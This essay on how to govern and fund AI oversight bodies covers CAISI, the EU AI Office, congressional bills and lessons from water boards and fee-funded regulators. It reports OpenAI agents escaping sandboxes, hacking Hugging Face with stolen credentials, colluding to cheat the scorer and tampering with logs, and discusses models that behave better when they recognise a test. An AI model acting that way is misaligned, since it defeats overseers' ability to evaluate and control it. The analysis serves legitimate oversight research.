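Some critics fear that the White House could change or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that the move would solve coordination problems with the Commerce Department. All of this could be true. The center may well get more done with direct access to the president, but only while the president is willing to hear unfavorable findings.

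The strongest reason for concern is that the center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the center made any findings or whether anyone softened them.

### Access as a right or a favour

Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office has a legal right to examine a model. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from the company behind a general-purpose model. If that information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the model and ask for access to its source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so they have hardly been tested.

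The UK institute, CAISI and METR all need a developer's agreement to test its models, though refusing CAISI, the American body, may be hard. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to new models. A company that expects to need the government's approval has a strong reason to let CAISI test its models. But that pressure comes from the current administration and could disappear under the next one.

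### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR soon called for AI companies to systematically record such incidents. For the most serious ones, it wanted independent researchers to investigate the causes or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

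OpenAI then brought METR in to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

In that time, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, had used an unsanctioned message board, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test they were taking. They then worked together for days on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The company let outsiders publish these findings, which suggests it wasn't trying to bury the story.

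OpenAI still set limits on the investigation and the report. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, and OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. That assurance is valuable, but readers cannot verify it, and METR could only assess what it had seen.

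A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not agree. The comparison is a good one because crash investigators don't need an airline's invitation, and the airline can't choose which days of a flight's history they may study.

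METR has to consider whether OpenAI will give it access again next year, and that may affect how it writes its reports, even if nobody mentions it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute.

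OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. In a public statement, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

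Each of the researchers gave a different account of the reason:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Account of the dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI said, but would not put in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR; talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email; she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it |
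| Mikita Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | He believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests |

The two sides disagree less about METR than it first appears. Korbak said that OpenAI had punished him for how he talked to METR, and did not say that it had punished him for talking to METR at all. OpenAI could have had a real rule about what staff may share with outsiders, and Korbak could have believed he was doing his job. Nobody outside the company can tell who is right without the messages or the rule he supposedly broke. Wang's account does not involve METR, so contact with METR probably does not explain all three dismissals.

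The dismissals affect oversight whoever is right, because an outside evaluator needs people inside the company who will explain how the systems work and where to look. Those people now know that a colleague in that role lost his job and believes it was because of how he did the work. In their joint letter, the three wrote that their dismissals might serve to justify ending OpenAI's work with METR or greatly reducing outside auditors' access. They also urged the company to keep its commitment to have outside safety auditors working inside the company.

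OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an evaluator who leaked them would soon have no access anywhere. But OpenAI alone judged whether there had been a breach. A written agreement could have settled in advance what staff were allowed to tell METR and who would judge a suspected breach.

### A voluntary accord with deadlines

In September 2026, Trump asked the leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to dates for carrying it out, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls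 and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

This is quick by government standards, and it gives the public some promises to check. But the auditors have no deadlines, and each company hires its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for financial audits, and an auditor who ignores them can be sued. AI auditing does not yet have comparable rules.

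### Three bills in Congress

Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
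| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

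The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in making access a right. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI. The bill would also let the center require companies to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe the center could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

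The FRONTIER Act has changed a great deal in six months. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 300 pages by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

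According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also have established the center in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. That would have made the center harder to abolish, but it would not have reduced the Secretary's control over it.

In July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a narrower version, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The latest version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Protecting state laws may therefore have lost the bill its Republican support.

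None of the bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again.

An agency with the legal power to block models would also need enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that a similar proposal for mandatory testing would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two,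 provided that Congress pays for the evaluators. On $10 million a year, CAISI would struggle to place a strong team in each company.

All three bills would also put the regulator in the same department as the center, which went through two directors in a few months. A statute can give a regulator strong powers but leave a cabinet secretary to decide whether to use them.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

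Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

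David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Such a charge reflects the worry that a large company will ask for rules it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. Anthropic's experts would also be well placed to influence the details.

The plan would let outsiders stop Anthropic's training runs, and the waiting period would hold back the leading companies most. A company trying to capture its regulator would not usually start by offering it those powers. The charge of regulatory capture would become more convincing if the final rules let developers choose their evaluators or write the tests, or if they put the same burden on small companies whose models posed little danger. The rest of the industry could also capture a weak regulator without any new law, by controlling the regulator's access.

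### How easily each instrument is undone

Political support for AI regulation has already swung back and forth. In 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models and governments met for a summit on AI safety. The US government later turned against regulation and tried to stop the states from regulating frontier AI. Bullock describes another shift after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. An oversight body has to survive such swings, and whether it can depends partly on the kind of instrument that supports it.

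| Instrument | Example | Who can undo it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | Biden's AI order of October 2023 | The president alone | Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025 |
| Agency policy | The 2024 rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | The office that issued it | A replacement in April 2025 dropped some duties and kept others |
| Statute | Colorado's AI Act | The legislature | The state replaced it in May 2026 |
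| Statute | The EU's AI Act | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | They deferred some duties to December 2027 |
| Voluntary agreement | The September 2026 accord | Any company that signed | The first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

The US AI Safety Institute outlived Biden's executive order on AI, which lasted less than fifteen months, because the Commerce Department had set up the institute and chose to keep it. A body with a weak legal basis can therefore survive a change of government. It may keep its staff and budget line while the new government gives it a different job.

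Agency policy can change piece by piece. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares successive federal rules on how agencies use AI. The 2024 rules gave people the right to be told when an agency was using AI in a decision about them, to opt out, to ask for human review and to appeal. The 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but removed the notice and the right to opt out. The duty to keep a list of AI systems, which dates from December 2020, survived both changes. This may be partly because Congress put the duty into a statute in 2022, though such a list also costs little and restricts nobody.

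Statutes are harder to undo, but the two in the table show that they are weakest just before they take effect. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The EU's duties for certain high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but shortly before then lawmakers postponed them by sixteen months. In both cases, companies had not yet built the law into their routines and were about to bear the cost of complying, while nobody was relying on its protection.

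The same could happen to the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object to the delay because AI advances so quickly. The delay would also give opponents 18 months to weaken the law before anyone had seen those measures work.

Voluntary agreements can move faster than legislation but are less binding. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while Congress has spent the same time revising bills. However, a company can leave the accord without a vote, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

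A rule can also fail without anyone repealing it. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements, fewer than 40% of which could be confirmed as carried out. Giella found that Trump's order to stop writing "artificial intelligence" had not reached every agency by December, although obeying it cost almost nothing. Testing frontier models costs far more, and a legislature that has made it compulsory still has to approve the money every year.

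## Designing an AI oversight body to last

The founders of an AI oversight body must decide who pays for it, who votes, what it must inspect, whom it employs, how wide its task is and when it revises its rules. These first decisions matter a great deal because institutions are hard to change once they exist, as *Foundations for the Future* warns. The water cases give fairly good guidance on money, votes and inspection. They help less with a technology that changes within months, or with a disaster that nobody could recover from.

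### Who should pay

A separate tax protected the Dutch water boards' funding, but the Flemish landowners who set their own dike tax kept it low. An AI oversight body could get its funding from yearly votes in a legislature, donations, fees from developers who hire it, or a compulsory levy.

Donations can keep an oversight body independent of AI companies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting AI systems that escape human control, recommends them for that reason. But it warns that company money sent through a foundation creates the same dependence as direct funding, and that any concentrated group of donors could capture the work. Donors can also lose interest, so donations are a poor main source of money for a body meant to last for generations.

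Letting developers hire their own inspectors is worse. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make AI companies pay into a common fund that the companies would have no part in running. The fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. All four researchers are affiliated with a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in such a scheme. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns that auditors who compete for a company's business may end up approving whatever it does.

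Others have proposed compulsory payments too. ControlAI, a campaign group, suggests funding a US regulator through fees on the companies it regulates. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists steady funding for oversight as one purpose of an AI tax. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is still little evidence on which arrangement works best.

An oversight body funded by a levy tied to developers' spending may cut its own income when it orders a company to stop a training run. A reserve would reduce this problem. Kalkar and colleagues would set money aside for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a panel to judge AI companies' answers about safety, with two years of funding in place before the panel publishes its first judgement.

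With such a reserve, a compulsory levy is the best main source of funding. The law should set the rate, so that legislators can change it but don't have to approve the funding every year.

### When testing grows faster than the budget

As an illustration, suppose an oversight body can do all of its testing today. The workload then doubles every year, the budget grows by 5% a year and each test costs the same as before. After five years, the share of the work that the body can cover is:

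1.05^5 / 2^5 = 1.276 / 32 ≈ 0.04, or about 4%

The body would have 28% more money than when it started, so its accounts could look healthy while it was failing at its task.

A levy set at a fixed percentage of developers' spending would grow with that spending. The table shows how much of the work the body could cover.

| Year | Budget grows 5% a year | Levy, if spending grows 50% a year | Levy, if spending doubles every year |
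| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 28% | 56% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 42% | 100% |
| 4 | 8% | 32% | 100% |
| 5 | 4% | 24% | 100% |

The levy does much better, but it fully keeps up with the workload only if spending grows as fast. If developers learned to build dangerous models cheaply, the body could have more to test and less money. Cheaper testing would help, but the cost of each test would have to fall by 47.5% every year for the 5% budget to keep up. AI systems might do some of the testing, but someone would have to check them too.

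The levy could be small. If the developers it covered together spent $100 billion a year, a rate of 0.1% would raise $100 million. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised the same sum for the American testing center in each year from 2027 to 2029, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### Payment without votes

The Dutch principle of "pay, say and interest" gives a say to those who pay. Suppose three developers each pay 30% of an AI levy, and seats on a 20-member board are allotted in proportion to payment. The three would hold 18 seats, and any two of them would have 12, enough to outvote everyone else. Requiring a two-thirds majority wouldn't stop the three from winning votes together. Limiting each company to two seats would leave the three with six, but the industry would still control the body if smaller developers took the other 14.

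Payment and votes therefore have to be separate. Everyone whom AI could harm has an interest in the body's work, though that interest is harder to measure than land behind a dike. Several institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and scientific academies, could each appoint some of the members. Long terms that end in different years would make it harder for one politician to replace the whole board quickly, as happened in New Orleans.

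*Who Can Say No?* offers a useful test of independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. Its panel would have members from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law, and a sector that uses AI. However, asset owners as well as AI companies would pay the levy that funds the panel, so the member from institutional investment would still be close to one group of payers.

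Developers could fairly complain that they had to fund a body whose costs they could not control. They should be able to see the accounts, comment on draft rules and appeal to a court. Giving them a vote on the budget would be too dangerous, as the owners at Gaternisse showed when they held up emergency dike repairs.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how far a company can separate itself from a body it pays for. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. Separate trustees must agree before a member's contract can end. But the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust, so the arrangement protects individual members better than the board's future.

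### A duty to inspect

Medieval dike inspections worked partly because every owner knew they were coming. The New Orleans inspections also took place every year, but inspectors checked only what they could see from the surface. An AI oversight body needs both a fixed duty to inspect and enough access to find hidden faults.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, proposes combining model tests with a permanent team that examines each developer's safety practices, similar to the Federal Reserve team that supervises the largest banks. Tests can show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability without the company responding, and examining the company can show that it never ran the tests it promised. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and within four business days of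 a major change.

ARI disagrees with Kalkar and colleagues about who should test AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues think the body that licenses private evaluators should not also evaluate systems, to avoid a conflict of interest. ARI would start with government examiners and add private ones only if a sound market developed, and the government would still do part of the testing in every area of risk. ARI has the better argument, because an office that stops testing may lose the ability to recognise a bad test. In Venice, the office that supervised the lagoon works relied on the builder's own studies.

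Regular inspection can also produce good paperwork but little safety. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes how companies adapt to rules and can satisfy formal requirements while the harm moves elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore make some visits without notice and look at models that a company uses only internally. They also need to return when a model changes, since a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

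The rule for a late inspection matters as much as the schedule. Under a proposal reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology, developers could release a model if the government did not finish testing it in time. With 4% coverage, that rule would allow the release of almost every model. It would be safer to make developers wait until testing is finished and let them go to court if the delay became unreasonable. This could delay harmless products, which is another reason to fund the testers properly.

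### Staff who can check the answers

Small Dutch boards could not afford engineers, and the old New Orleans levee district had only three. A regulator without experts may have the legal right to see everything and still not understand it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can require transparency without being able to tell whether a system is transparent.

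The Great American AI Act draft would have let the testing center pay technical experts more than the normal civil-service scale. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on LessWrong, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July dropped that power, authorised no funding for the new office and gave it very little power to charge fees. Yet the office would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised bill, but the July version is still a good example of a proposal that creates duties before the means to carry them out.

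Hiring experts from the industry makes capture more likely. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public records of private meetings and enough in-house expertise to verify companies' claims. ARI would rotate the teams that examine each developer. Kalkar and colleagues would keep evaluators away from any company in which they or their close family own shares.

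Rules against past or later work for frontier developers could put off the people the body most needs, because most experts have worked for one and many expect to do so again. High pay, rotation and a ban on owning shares would probably deter fewer good applicants than a long ban on later jobs. A waiting period before taking such jobs still makes sense for senior officials who decide whether a model may go ahead.

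Britain could also keep the AI Security Institute as a source of expertise and create a separate regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests this might protect the institute's cooperation with companies. The regulator would still need its own experts, because otherwise it would depend on an institute that had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

### One task with adjustable limits

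The New Orleans levee district spent more time on its businesses than on flood control, so an AI oversight body should not also have to promote the AI industry. The body must also decide which companies or systems to cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. ARI would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

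Kalkar and colleagues object that a narrow focus on catastrophic risk leaves out everyday harm. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an independent check. They are right about this gap, but one body would struggle to cover every employer, school and hospital that uses AI. It is better to keep the frontier body small and give everyday uses to the regulators that already know those fields.

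An oversight body with a narrow scope has to be able to change it. If developers need half as much computing power each year to build an equally capable model, then after three years a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model would need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not have brought back models that fell below it because they needed less computing power. ARI wants regular reviews of the threshold and eventually a definition based on what models can do, which would be much less prone to drift.

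### Fee-funded regulators for reactors and medicines

Companies already help pay for their own supervision in nuclear power and medicines. Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100% of its budget, excluding some activities, through fees, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives both fees from drug companies and money from Congress.

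| | Nuclear regulator | Medicines regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Budget request of $971.5 million for 2026 | $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees collected in 2025 |
| Dependence on fees | $819.4 million to recover in 2026 | $3.6 billion of the FDA's $6.8 billion budget request for 2026, from all its user fees |
| How fees work | Annual fees, plus charges for licensing and inspection | Companies negotiate fees and review goals with the FDA, and Congress approves them |
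| Main weakness | A president can push for lower fees | The power to collect fees expires every five years |

These sums, reported by the NRC, the FDA and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, show that an industry can support a large regulator. The NRC's budget request is roughly ninety times the $10–11 million a year that the American AI testing center now receives.

Most of the NRC's fee income does not depend on how many applications it handles. In the March proposal, annual fees were $630.3 million and service fees were $189.4 million, or about 23% of the total, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). An AI oversight body could similarly fund its permanent staff with a yearly levy and charge by the hour for large tests. It would then have less reason to approve risky work just to keep collecting fees.

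Politics can still affect fee income. The NRC charges $337 an hour for professional work but only $154 for some work on advanced reactors. It has also set fixed caps on service fees to carry out a presidential order, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. Lower fees may help new companies enter the market, but then someone else must cover the cost or the regulator must do less.

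The FDA shows how payers can have influence without votes. Companies negotiate with the agency over their fees and its goals for review times, and Congress must then renew the arrangement. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that in the latest talks companies questioned the agency's increased spending, and the agency explained pay rises and severance payments. Companies can reasonably ask where their money goes, but an AI developer in the same position could bargain for shorter tests.

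The FDA keeps a reserve. It carried $414 million in drug fees into later years, or between three and four months of its 2025 spending from those fees. An AI oversight body might need a larger reserve, especially if it could order a pause that reduced its own income.

Drug companies also have reason to want a capable regulator, because they need its approval to sell a new medicine. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby group, credits the fees with largely ending the delay in getting new medicines to American patients. An AI developer that can release a model without approval has much less to lose if the oversight body runs out of money. Fees are therefore more likely to last if developers need the body's approval before release.

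### Where the comparison with dikes is weakest

Most people who paid for a dike also lived or owned land behind it. AI developers, however, pay to build something that may harm other people, so a levy on polluters is a closer model for funding AI oversight than a dike tax. The Dutch water boards charge for polluted water, and Holland once had a levy on peat diggers.

The case for keeping payers out of the vote is stronger for AI than it was for dikes, because a developer may bear so little of the harm its model does. A pollution charge can also reward companies that pollute less. An AI levy based on spending does not reward safety, because careful and reckless developers with equal budgets pay the same. The body could add charges for repeat tests after a failure, but it would have to watch for companies hiding problems to avoid paying.

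Unlike water, an advanced model can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. In 1,000 independent tests that it did not recognise, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once. If it recognised 900 of them and behaved well in those, it would have about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000. Adding more tests that it recognised would not make its misbehaviour any more likely to be detected.

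The oversight body needs evidence from ordinary use, such as logs and incident reports, and tests that look like ordinary work. It also needs tools to examine what happens inside a model. Even these might fail against a model that hides its behaviour well enough, and dike inspectors had no comparable problem. If the body cannot tell whether its tests still work, it should say so publicly instead of passing the model.

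AI changes too quickly for the water boards' timetables. The Dutch government reviews its flood standards every twelve years, but an AI test can become useless within months. AI risks also cross borders more easily than floodwater, and there is no world government to make countries share the work, as the Habsburgs made some Flemish boards do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that uneven rules create havens for developers, and suggests that agreement between the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would deter much of this.

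A national levy can at least reach foreign companies that sell in the country. The head of the French AI company Mistral has proposed a charge on the revenue of all commercial AI providers in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. He wants the money for culture rather than safety, but an oversight levy could apply to the same revenue. Such a levy would not reach a dangerous model that a foreign developer kept for itself.

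The most serious difference is that there might be no second attempt after a first AI failure. The Dutch rebuilt after the 1953 flood. Van Dantzig's calculation included a reserve that could pay for each future flood, which makes sense only if people survive to rebuild. An AI oversight body can't count on learning from its worst disaster, so it has to act on near misses and practise its emergency powers. *Who Can Say No?* asks each company for evidence that it has stopped a system or that outsiders have tested its ability to do so. The New Orleans inspectors opened and closed their floodgates for much the same reason.

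Emergency powers also have to work quickly. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could stop development or use of a model at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This deadline limits abuse and probably leaves the government enough time to prepare a first case.

### The case against a permanent body

A body can last for centuries without doing its job well, as the Bedford Level Corporation did in the Fens. A permanent AI body might keep testing for old dangers because its staff know how to test for them. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence can leave people unprotected. Gaikwad and colleagues take this dilemma from the International AI Safety Report.

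Permanent rules can also protect the largest companies. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for inspections, a company with a budget of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with a budget of $100 million would spend 20%. A levy based on spending would be fairer to small companies, and lighter duties for less capable models would also help. Neither solves the problem completely, because a large company can still afford more lawyers to influence the rules.

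The regulator may itself become a danger, which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats as a serious limitation of any central authority, including the one it proposes. A government with the power to halt models could use it against companies that displeased it. Court review and published reasons reduce this risk, but a permanent mandate would give every later government the same power.

Ball (2025) proposes a less centralised system in which private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers could try different methods, and a bad one could lose its licence without the whole system failing. But developers that don't want inspections can stay out, and those that join may favour the easiest certifier. ARI argues that private evaluators should be liable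 for negligence once public safety depends on their work. Competition could improve the tests, but it is a poor replacement for a public body that can inspect every frontier developer.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and permanent mandates differ most in what happens when legislators do nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | If legislators do nothing | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
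| Expiry date | ARI's blueprint, after nine years | The powers end | Opponents can win by delaying a vote |
| Scheduled review | Dutch flood standards, every twelve years | The existing standards continue | Officials may treat the review as a formality |
| Permanent mandate | Bedford Level Corporation | The body continues | Bad rules and powerful incumbents stay in place |

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the body, and sceptics may accept a temporary law when they would reject a permanent one. ARI would add reviews of each function in the later years and an assessment by the Government Accountability Office, so that Congress has evidence before it votes on renewal.

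The FDA's drug fees show the danger of funding that expires unless Congress renews it. The present authority runs out on 30 September 2027, and BIO notes that the agency would then lose its power to collect the fees. Three other major FDA fee programmes expire by the end of the same financial year, according to the National Law Review. Drug companies usually have good reason to support renewal. AI developers might not, and a company that wanted weaker oversight would only have to keep Congress from agreeing on renewal in time.

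The body, its inspection duty and its levy should therefore have no automatic end date. Legislators could still abolish them, but only by a vote. Technical rules should be much easier to change. The body should review its tests and thresholds at least once a year, and sooner if models start to pass a test too easily or an incident reveals a new danger. Every five years, independent reviewers could carry out a wider review of whether the body still does any good, and the legislature could be required to vote on their findings.

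The reviews must also allow rules to become less strict. ARI would let technical standards relax as safety science advances, but never below the level of safety already required. That minimum would stop developers from gradually weakening their promises, but it could also preserve a safety margin that later evidence showed to be unnecessary. The Dutch government, by contrast, could propose lower flood standards on some islands after better simulations. An oversight body should be able to relax a rule if it publishes its evidence and reviewers who gain nothing from the lower cost agree.

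If a law can pass only with an expiry date, it should at least include a grace period. In 1571, England let drainage rules stay in force for up to a year after a commission's term ended. An AI law could keep the inspectors and the levy in place for two years after the expiry date, which would give a newly elected legislature time to decide whether to renew it.
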